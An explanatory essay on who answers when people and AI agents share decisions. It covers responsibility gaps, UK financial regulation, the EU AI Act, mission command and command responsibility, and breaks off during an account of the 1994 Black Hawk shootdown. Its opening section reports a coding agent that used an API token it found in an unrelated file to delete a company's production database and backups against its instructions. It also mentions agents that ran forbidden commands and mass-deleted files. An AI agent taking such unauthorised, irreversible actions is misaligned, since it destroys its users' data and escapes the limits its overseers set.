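# Who answers when many people and AI agents decide together: distributed command and accountability

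## Who decides and who answers: the basic terms and an example

Distributed command is an arrangement in which several people or AI agents hold real authority over parts of one joint decision. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using tools, spending money or instructing other agents. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, often alongside people, whose actions together produce one result. Many of these systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Armies, ministries and companies split decisions among many people long before AI agents existed, and they had to settle who would answer when a decision went wrong. AI agents make this question harder because they now take some of the steps instead of people. An incident from April 2026 shows the difficulty, even though it involved only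 one agent.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers worked from. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its storage from another company, Railway.

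The founder, Jer Crane, posted an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside that volume. The most recent backup that PocketOS could still recover was three months old.

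The next day, a Saturday, people came to rental counters to collect cars for which the firms no longer had bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disaster, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that his team had restored all the data 30 minutes after reaching Crane, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

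Four companies had a hand in the deletion, and each controlled a different part of what made it possible:

- PocketOS chose the agent, wrote safety rules for the project and kept the token in a file that the agent could read.
- Anysphere built the tool around the model, including its standing instructions and the points at which it stops to ask a person for approval.
- Anthropic trained the model, and so influenced how readily it would guess when it could have asked.
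- Railway designed the tokens, the delete command and the place where the backups lived.

The parties disagree about some of this. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's engineer Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens limited to one workspace or project existed, and that PocketOS's token happened to be the widest kind. But Abdelwahab conceded that the screens for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to deletions sent by programs.

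Much of the public blamed Crane. The French magazine Numerama used a typical comment in its headline, translated as "It's entirely this guy's fault" (Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). Critics told Crane that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, printed the reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it." In September, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, described another coding agent, Claude Code, that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

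### Authority, cause, moral responsibility, accountability and liability

The quarrel over PocketOS arises partly because people use "responsible" to mean several different things. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated four senses of the word in 1968. For decisions that people and AI agents share, it helps to distinguish five notions.

Authority is the recognised power to make or stop a decision. PocketOS had authority over its own data. The agent had no authority to delete anything, because nobody had asked it to and, by its own later account, its instructions ruled out destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. But it had a working token, and Railway's system checked only that. Abdelwahab writes that the system treated the request exactly as it would have treated one from an engineer's script. The agent therefore had the capability to delete data but not the authority.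 Crane and the critics disagreed partly because one side meant permission and the other meant access.

Causal contribution means having made a difference to the outcome, and it is the most widely shared of the five. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss, as would a 48-hour delay on the delete command or the agent checking with a human before it acted. Backups stored elsewhere would have reduced the loss to an inconvenience. No single company controlled all of these safeguards.

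Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if they are a fitting target of blame or praise for it, which usually requires some control over the outcome and some foresight of it. In this case, it is hard to find a company that both foresaw the deletion and could have stopped it. PocketOS controlled where the token was, but Crane says that nobody there knew how much the token could do. Railway knew what its tokens could do but had no way of knowing what was in PocketOS's files. Anysphere didn't know about this token, but it had reason to expect this general kind of trouble. By Crane's account, a member of the Cursor team had acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands that its user had forbidden. One could still call any of these companies careless, and people did.

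Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked. Crane calls this a confession, although text that a model generates after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. Accountability also requires consequences, and the agent had no job, money or licence to lose. Crane had to answer to the rental firms, which can take their business elsewhere. Railway answered in public and changed its product. When Tom's Hardware covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

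Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it, with or without moral fault. Companies try to settle much of it in advance by contract. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, users bear all the risk of relying on the tool's suggestions. These terms took effect on 13 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises such documents. A user who switches on the feature that runs code without review is "solely responsible" for the results, and the terms specifically mention data loss. (Crane did not say whether PocketOS had switched the feature on.) The terms cap Anysphere's own liability at the past six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

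The other suppliers' contracts also put much of the responsibility on the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether the model's outputs suit the purpose and where a human should review them, and neither side owes the other more than the past twelve months' fees for most kinds of damage. The customer here was presumably Anysphere, so PocketOS may have had no contract with Anthropic. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers liable for every use of the access Railway gives them and responsible for making their own backups, though PocketOS may have been on a different contract. A court might not enforce all of these terms. As written, they leave most of the loss with PocketOS, even though its suppliers had designed several of the parts that failed. The rental firms had even less say in any of this. Crane wrote that PocketOS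 had contacted lawyers.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Political theorists call part of this the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for what many people each helped to bring about. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) traces the idea to work by Dennis Thompson in 1980 and Mark Bovens in 1998. The usual examples are bureaucracies and corporations.

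The two philosophers apply it to automated driving. A driver operates a car with the help of an automated system. One company built the car, a second supplied its digital systems, a third may have supplied the machine learning, and the data came partly from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the drivers. Suppose the car crashes, and somebody could in principle have avoided the crash. Each party may be able to say truthfully that they could not reasonably have predicted it, or could not have prevented it alone.

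A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harmful outcome but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. He argued that human responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that people find it very hard or impossible to predict and control a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings and from the other agents it deals with. So no one meets the conditions for responsibility when such a machine does harm. Matthias concluded that society must either do without these machines or accept that no human is responsible for what they do.

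The two problems are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. In a problem of many hands, someone may well be to blame, and better records or a proper investigation could show who. In a true responsibility gap, no one would be to blame even if every fact were known. The PocketOS case looks mostly like a problem of many hands, since several people could have taken an ordinary precaution, though it also seems to involve some of the unpredictability Matthias describes. Philosophers dispute whether true gaps ever occur, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept itself is defective.

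Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons to care. The more easily designers, operators and regulators can escape blame, the less reason they have to prevent harm. Victims become less likely to get compensation. They also lose a legitimate target for their anger, which may lead to a search for a scapegoat.

### A constructed example: the refused claim

The following case is invented, and it puts several agents and two people into one decision.

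The head of claims at an insurance company gives a multi-agent system the goal of clearing the backlog of household claims and stopping payment of invalid ones. An orchestrator splits up the work. A document agent extracts the facts from the claim forms, a fraud agent looks for signs of dishonesty, and the orchestrator queues the proposed refusals for a human reviewer, who can approve or reject each one.

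One customer took out a policy that began on 1 June. A pipe burst on 5 June, and the customer wrote the date as 05/06, which the document agent reads as 6 May. The fraud agent never opens the form. It receives 6 May as a settled fact, compares it with the start of the policy, and concludes that the damage happened 26 days before the cover began. Given that date, that is a reasonable ground for suspicion. The orchestrator adds the claim to the queue with a one-line reason. The reviewer approves 300 refusals in 20 minutes, or four seconds each. At five minutes a file, the same queue would have taken 25 hours. The customer, whose claim was valid, gets a letter of refusal.

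The head of claims had authority over the goal, and the reviewer had authority over each refusal. The error began with the document agent, which had no authority. Liability is probably the easiest to assign, because the customer's contract is with the insurer. Moral responsibility is much less clear. The head of claims never saw the claim. The reviewer had access to the form and could have stopped the refusal, but may also be what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

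It also matters which kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems with different causes.

A culpability gap exists when nobody is a fair target of blame for a wrong, because nobody had the necessary intention, knowledge or control. Whether the refused claim is an example may depend on why the reviewer spent four seconds on each file. If the reviewer chose that pace, it looks like ordinary negligence. If the workload left no alternative, the blame shifts towards whoever set the workload, but that person may not be a fair target either, since they perhaps had no reason to expect misread dates.

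The moral accountability gap is about explanation. People owe one another reasons for what they do, at least sometimes, and an opaque system can leave them unable to give any. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. Similarly, if the customer telephoned, the reviewer could repeat that the damage came before the cover began but could not say why anyone believed it.

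Public bodies must also explain their actions to a public forum, such as a parliament or a court. A public accountability gap appears when AI shifts their discretion to technical experts and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise. This would not normally apply to a private insurer, but it would apply to a state benefits office that ran the same agents on applications for support.

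The active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when the people who design, run or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. At the insurer, somebody built a queue that let a person approve 300 refusals in 20 minutes, and nobody thought it was their job to ask what would happen if a date was wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci knew of no earlier work that treated this gap as a separate problem.

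Fixing one gap can leave the others open. The insurer could meet its liability by paying the customer in full, with interest, even if no one there could explain the refusal and the queue stayed as it was. The customer might reasonably want more than the money. The reviewer gave the final approval, the head of claims set the goal, someone else chose and connected the agents, and the company as a whole profits from the speed. Must one human answer for the refusal, and if so, which one?

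## The view that one named person must answer

Some people would say that one human must answer for the refused claim, and that everyone should know who it is before anything goes wrong. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for about three decades, gave the best-known statement of this view. The American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox* dates it to congressional testimony in 1961, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* has a fuller version. Rickover said that responsibility can only reside in a single individual. "You may delegate it," he said, "but it is still with you." He added that people who deny their responsibility, or fail to notice it, still have it. As a test, he proposed that if you can't point to the person who is responsible when something goes wrong, then no one was ever really responsible.

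Rickover's words allow for more than one responsible person. He said that you may share responsibility with others, but your own portion does not shrink when you do. By that reasoning, ten people could each be fully responsible for one reactor. He rejected the idea that a group can be responsible when nobody in it is. He complained that large organisations divided up their programmes and that people then excused bad work by saying "I am not responsible".

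Holding this view also required a lot of work from Rickover himself. He had key staff report to him directly and regularly, in plain English, on the problems they had found. He dismissed "management information systems" as a way for managers to avoid the drudgery of finding out what was going wrong. An orchestrator that sends a one-line reason for each refused claim up to the person in charge is roughly that kind of system.

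### The pilot in command

Aviation law comes close to Rickover's ideal. Under US federal rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the regulator a written report if asked. One person therefore has the power to decide, the responsibility for the result and the duty to explain it. Under the international rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible whether or not they are handling the controls, including when a co-pilot or an autopilot is flying.

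Making one person answerable suits a flight, because somebody may have to choose within seconds and the pilot in command can take the controls. But the pilot answers alone only for the part of the work that one person can see and act on. On scheduled US flights, the pilot and the dispatcher, a licensed specialist on the ground, are jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight, and the airline is responsible for operational control.

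### The Senior Managers Regime in UK finance

British banks had no equivalent of a pilot in command when they failed in 2008. A parliamentary commission later found that an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" had protected senior bankers from enforcement. The commission recommended a new approach, and the Senior Managers Regime followed in 2016, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality?* The regime started with banks and covered most regulated financial firms by 2021. Two regulators run it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England.

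Under the regime, a firm gives the regulator a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, setting out the parts of the business that person answers for. Larger firms also draw up a map showing how the statements fit together. The regulators list responsibilities that somebody must hold. They normally expect one holder for each, but firms can sometimes split or share them. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that the FCA is issuing guidance on when this is allowed.

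Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules. They may delegate only to an appropriate person, and they must oversee that person's work.

Suppose the insurer with the 300 refusals is British. To punish a senior manager under the duty of responsibility, the regulator must first prove that the firm broke a rule. That may be easy, because insurers must not reject claims unreasonably. Next, it must prove that the person was a senior manager at the time and was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred. The statement of responsibilities is meant to settle this. Last, it must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament passed a law in 2013 that would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably,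 but it moved this burden to the regulator in 2016.

The senior manager in this case doesn't know about the misread date, but that alone would not be a defence. A regulator would ask whether the manager had ever checked how long the reviewer spent on each file, which any activity log would show. The regime therefore addresses the active responsibility gap, in which nobody thinks prevention is their job. It also directs the main question to someone senior rather than the reviewer, although basic conduct rules apply to most staff.

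### Enforcement and reform

Regulators have rarely used these powers. The FCA, replying to a freedom of information request in about 2020, counted 34 investigations involving a senior manager. By then the regime covered nearly 50,000 firms, most of them for only a short time. In 2023 a similar request by the consultancy Bovill turned up one enforcement action, or 1.5% of investigations, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. More than half of the investigations were still open. The one person punished was Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. The regulators had fined him about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter. Because the case was about Staley's own conduct, it is weak evidence of whether a manager can be made to answer for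 what others do.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and the move went badly wrong. The PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* puts the fines on TSB itself at £48.5 million, nearly 600 times as much. A manager who accepts an orchestrator's report that every agent has finished its task correctly would be in a similar position to Abarca.

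The other case concerned Wyelands Bank, whose former chief executive, Iain Hunter, had to pay £118,808, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* says the PRA did not fine the bank because the bank was winding down and short of money. Personal accountability can therefore still work where a penalty on the company would not. But A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* says that Hunter had at various times done some or all of the work of the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief finance officer. Firms separate these jobs partly so that their holders can check one another. The responsible person at Wyelands was easy to identify, but that did not prevent the breaches. A&O Shearman counted this as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules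 since 2016, and the second about reasonable steps.

Such low numbers could mean that managers behave better because they know they could be next, or that the threat is mostly empty. Regulators also have less public tools, such as the attestation, in which a senior manager personally confirms something to the regulator in writing. A&O Shearman's *New UK regulatory landscape* reports that the regulators have been using attestations much more often while opening fewer enforcement cases. The PRA published its own evaluation in December 2020, and most of the firms it surveyed believed that the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, and there was no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime.

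The government has since decided to keep the named managers and remove much of the paperwork around them. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded, after ten years of the regime, that several of the statutory requirements "don't deliver additional improvements in governance or conduct". The main target is certification, under which firms check every year that certain staff below the top level are fit for their jobs. Some firms told the Treasury that this meant thousands of assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. Others warned against cutting the number of senior roles too far, because the remaining managers might then carry a disproportionate share of responsibility.

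The first changes took effect in April 2026. Firms now have up to six months to report changes to a statement of responsibilities, and HFW explains that if there are several changes in that time, they only need to submit the latest version. A firm could move responsibility for a set of AI agents from one manager to a second and then to a third within six months, and the regulator might never receive the version that named the second. This probably matters little for a bank's ordinary departments, but it could matter for agents that a firm reorganises every few weeks.

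In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without first getting its approval as they must now. The duty of responsibility would stay. The FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year, but concedes that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent trouble. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* share that worry. The consultation closes in January 2027.

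### What accountability does to judgement

The case for a named person depends on people deciding better when they know they will have to answer for the decision. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research on this in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn before they form an opinion that they will have to justify themselves, and they must not know which answer their audience prefers. The audience should be well informed, be interested in accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how the person reached the decision than about how it turned out.

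Accountability produces worse results under other conditions. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who learn only after a decision that they must explain it tend to look for arguments in its favour. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing investment when they expected to be judged on how they had decided rather than on the results.

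Accountability can also make people avoid deciding. In an experiment that Tetlock and Richard Boettger published in 1994, participants played officials who had to decide whether a drug with known risks should be on the market. They tolerated more risk from a drug already on sale than from one that was not. Having to justify the decision strengthened this bias and made participants more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else. A named person might refuse to switch on an AI system that would help people, or refuse to switch off a harmful one, because the status quo is easier to defend.

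Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer errors from automation bias (relying too much on an automated aid) when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) draws on this result for teams of people and AI.

So it matters what a named person answers for. The insurer's reviewer presumably answers to a manager who obviously wants the backlog gone, and the easy way to satisfy that manager is to approve quickly. If the reviewer knew in advance that a colleague would reopen 20 files at random and ask how each decision was made, the reviewer would have a reason to read them. The "reasonable steps" test has some of the right features, since it concerns the process and managers know about it beforehand. But an investigation usually follows a bad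 outcome, often years later, and managers may prepare for it by collecting documents that will look good. British firms already maintain "reasonable steps frameworks", and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a number of them are revisiting theirs, while the FCA is now looking at how senior managers can meet their duties when the firm uses AI.

### What the rules for AI require

Rules for AI generally do not name one person, and none of this shows that they should. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with the people who oversee high-risk systems. These include systems that help public authorities decide who gets welfare benefits. They probably do not include systems that handle household insurance claims, since the Act's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

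Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system. The article sets no number of overseers except when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border work is exempt.

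Article 26 covers use and requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Responsibility Before Automation*, from the newsletter executablecompany, turns these conditions into practical questions about what the person can see, what they can change, and what happens when they say no. The insurer's reviewer had the formal power to reject a refusal. If the workload was fixed, however, the reviewer did not have time to use that power and so probably lacked the necessary support.

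Neither article penalises the overseer for the system's mistakes, and the duties and fines fall on the provider and the deployer. These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts or medical devices.

Singapore published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, its guidance specifically for AI agents, on 22 January 2026. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, so it creates no new legal duties. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the framework's four steps: assess the risks and limit the agents' powers, ensure human accountability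 at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help end users to act responsibly through transparency and training. Under the framework, organisations, including those that buy their agents from someone else, should divide responsibilities among their own teams and outside suppliers and decide at which points a human must approve an action.

| Rule | Who must hold the role | How many people | Who faces the penalty |
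|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot in command | The pilot in command | One per flight, with joint duties before departure | The pilot; the airline for its own breaches |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | A senior manager for each responsibility | Normally one, sometimes shared | The firm; the manager too, if they failed to take reasonable steps |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whoever oversees the system | No set number; two for remote biometric matches | The provider |
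| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People whom the deployer assigns | No set number | The deployer |
| Singapore's framework | People whom the organisation chooses | Several, in different roles | Nobody; the framework is voluntary |

### A name for every decision

Management advice tends to go further than the law. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that of the 29 who responded, 55% agreed and 17% strongly agreed (21 people in total), while 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral.

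Most of the panel's reasons were about people evading responsibility. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents that "decide" makes it easier for firms and governments to launder responsibility: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents this way. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would accept treating them this way outside high-stakes decisions. The vote shows what 29 invited experts believe, not that such governance has failed anywhere. Someone could also agree with the panel's statement and still reject the idea of one responsible human.

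The article on the panel, by Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe, makes two recommendations that seem to conflict. One is "Name a human accountable for every decision", since regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. The next is "Govern the system, not the agent", so that responsibility extends to the developers, the company that deploys the agents and the people who decided what to use them for. SmarterArticles argues that in practice a company will find it much easier to name someone than to govern a system. The person named may then be an employee who signed off on something they could not inspect or stop.

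The main problem is the phrase "every decision". The insurer's agents made thousands of small decisions, such as how to read 05/06, and no human could meaningfully answer for each one. If the company names someone for each refusal, it will name the reviewer, because the reviewer clicked. The person named for the whole claims system would instead be someone who can slow the queue, add reviewers or replace the document agent. The UK regime takes this second approach. The named manager answers for how an area of the business runs, and the regulator can still punish the firm. The two recommendations are compatible if the first is changed to say "for every system".

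Even then, one named person may not be enough. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, also published by *MIT Sloan Management Review*, gives the opposite advice. It argues that searching for a single culprit is failing as AI takes over more decisions, and recommends distributing ownership across teams. At a panel described in Esade's *Who's really in charge?* (2026), the engineer Xavier Domingo i Albin asked how anyone would detect an error among hundreds of cooperating agents, and who would be responsible. Migle Laukyte, a law professor on the same panel, argued that humans should set the goals and remain accountable for the outcomes, which leaves open whether one person or many should answer.

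### The captain of the ship

American courts once applied a strong version of the single-person view to surgical teams. Under the "captain of the ship" doctrine, a surgeon was liable for the negligence of everyone who assisted in the operating room, even if the surgeon had done nothing wrong and the hospital employed the assistants.

The "captain of the ship" doctrine takes its name from *McConnell v. Williams*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1949. An obstetrician had left a newborn to a hospital intern, who mishandled the silver nitrate that doctors then put in babies' eyes to prevent infection. The child lost the sight of one eye. The court ruled that a jury could hold the obstetrician liable, and compared a surgeon's control of an operating room to a captain's command of everyone on board. It reasoned that an unconscious patient needs somebody in complete charge. Pennsylvania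 also did not allow patients to sue charitable hospitals for negligence, and an intern was unlikely to have much money, so an injured patient who could not sue the surgeon might get nothing.

Both reasons for the doctrine weakened. Pennsylvania abolished the immunity of charitable hospitals in 1965, as many other states did around that time, so patients could sue the institution that employed the staff. Surgery also became more specialised. In 1977 the Supreme Court of Texas rejected the doctrine in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital*, a case about a sponge left inside a patient after nurses miscounted. The court held that surgeons should be liable for hospital staff only under the ordinary rules of agency, which depend on whether the surgeon had the right to control the work. West Virginia's highest court also rejected the doctrine in 1987, in a case about an injury during anaesthesia, and observed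 that surgeons no longer always have the right to control everyone in the room. A few states, including Colorado, have kept the doctrine.

The doctrine went further than Rickover's argument required and further than the UK regime, which punishes managers only for their own failures. Its history suggests that people seek compensation from a captain when no one else can be made to pay. Something similar could happen with AI agents. A person who runs agents from several suppliers has about as much control over how each was trained as a surgeon has over an anaesthetist's technique, and perhaps less. Yet the contracts in the PocketOS case capped what the suppliers would owe and left most of the loss with the customer. If courts enforce such terms, injured people will have the same reason to sue the individual nominally in charge as patients had when hospitals were immune.

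## Mission command: decisions made below, responsibility kept above

Rickover coped with distance by having key staff report to him constantly. Armies in combat often cannot do that. A commander may be miles away and out of radio contact when a subordinate has to act, but still answers for what the unit does. Many Western armies handle this through mission command, in which the commander says what the unit must achieve and why, and subordinates decide how.

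### What each level decides

A mission order states the purpose of the operation, the situation that should exist at its end, the limits on what subordinates may do, and how much risk the commander will accept. Suppose a colonel needs to keep an enemy column from crossing a river before dawn. In a detailed order, the colonel would tell a captain which bridge to hold and where to put each platoon. In a mission order, the colonel would say that the column must still be on the far bank at dawn because the rest of the brigade needs that long to withdraw. The colonel would also forbid shelling the town and accept the loss of vehicles. If the captain then finds the enemy building a second bridge two miles upstream, the captain can move the company there without asking, knowing that the purpose is to give the brigade time to withdraw.

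The captain must still obey the limits and tell the colonel about the move as soon as possible. Werner Widder, a German general, wrote that the leader on the spot judges whether the situation has changed so much that an order no longer applies, and must justify any departure from it afterwards. Similarly, the pilot in command may depart from the aviation regulator's rules in an emergency, but can be required to explain why afterwards.

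*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine that "it is not possible to exercise mission command" without a clear statement of the commander's intent. The doctrine also makes initiative a duty, so a captain who stayed at the useless bridge because the order mentioned it would have failed, even though nobody could point to a broken rule.

US joint doctrine allows commanders to delegate authority, but they "may not absolve themselves of the responsibility" for the mission. A US Army regulation on command makes them responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do" and also lets them hold their soldiers responsible for how they use the authority delegated to them. A captain therefore answers to a colonel for the company, and the colonel answers to a general for the captain. This is close to Rickover's view that sharing responsibility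 doesn't reduce anyone's portion of it.

### An uneven record

The approach grew out of reforms in the Prussian army from 1858, when a cabinet order warned senior officers against intervening too early. German officers argued about it for decades, and critics feared that it would destroy discipline. Both sides could cite the Battle of Königgrätz in 1866, where Prince Frederick Charles attacked the Austrians on his own initiative and came close to disaster before another Prussian army arrived. Admirers have often credited the victory to independent subordinates, though several of them had ignored their orders.

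Historians dispute how consistently even the Germans practised mission command. Marco Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that junior commanders rarely acted independently, partly because better communications let their superiors supervise them closely. A German training document of 1944 put departures from orders at about 5%.

American doctrine began adopting mission command in the 1980s, and British, Canadian and Australian doctrine followed in the 1990s. NATO has since made it the alliance's overall command philosophy. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) replaced a 2012 edition and brought back the term "command and control", according to the Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. The new manual defines the term as the authority that "a properly designated commander" exercises over forces in carrying out a mission. So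 subordinates' freedom still depends on having an identifiable person above them.

Practice has lagged behind the manuals. General Stephen Townsend, who then ran the Army's training and doctrine, said many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' chances to lead. Søren Sjøgren and Niklas Nilsson, who studied senior NATO officers in 2025, found that commanders read the same doctrine differently. The manuals are therefore good evidence of how armies want authority and responsibility to fit together, but much weaker evidence of how they do in the field.

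### When a commander is guilty

Doctrine makes commanders responsible for everything, but criminal law doesn't. A colonel might lose a command because a soldier crashed a truck, though no court would convict the colonel of dangerous driving.

The modern law of command responsibility starts with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while troops there killed tens of thousands of civilians. American prosecutors charged that he had "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander" to control his troops, not that he had ordered the killings. Yamashita replied that he had not known about the atrocities, that American attacks had wrecked his communications, and that he had lacked real control over the naval troops in Manila, where many of the killings took place. A US military commission sentenced him to death in December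 1945.

The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, by six votes to two. It held that the law of war requires commanders to take the measures within their power to protect civilians and prisoners, but it did not review the evidence against Yamashita. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that the charge never alleged that Yamashita had known of the crimes. He argued that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and were now condemning him for losing it. The Army hanged Yamashita in February 1946. People still disagree about whether he was executed for his own failure or because of the position he held.

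Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is more precise. For a military commander to be guilty of crimes that troops committed, prosecutors must prove several things:

- The commander had effective control over the troops. Holding a rank above them is not enough.
- The commander knew that they were committing the crimes or were about to, or should have known in the circumstances.
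- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution.
- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the troops properly.

Civilian superiors get a more lenient knowledge test. They must have known, or have consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crimes.

Article 28 therefore punishes commanders for their own failures, although the verdict lists their troops' crimes. Lawyers disagree about whether this makes the commander a party to those crimes or guilty of a separate one. A commander who did everything reasonable should be acquitted, however terrible the crimes. This rule helped Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, in 2018. The court had convicted him over murders, rapes and looting by his troops in the Central African Republic.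 The appeals judges overturned the conviction by three votes to two, partly because they found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for a distant commander to act against troops in a foreign country.

The "reasonable steps" test for British senior managers has much the same structure. Under both rules, whether the person in charge is held responsible depends on what they controlled, what a competent person in that position would have noticed, and what they did about it. Neither rule works well if that person's control was only formal.

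### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which had enforced a no-fly zone for about three years. The weather was clear, and a radar plane assigned to track them was flying nearby.

Several groups each held some of the authority over the flight. A brigadier general commanded the whole task force. The crew of the AWACS radar plane controlled aircraft in the zone and warned them of threats, and an officer on board represented the air commander. The Army ran its own helicopter flights. The lead F-15 pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, could decide to fire under the rules of engagement once he had identified a target as hostile.

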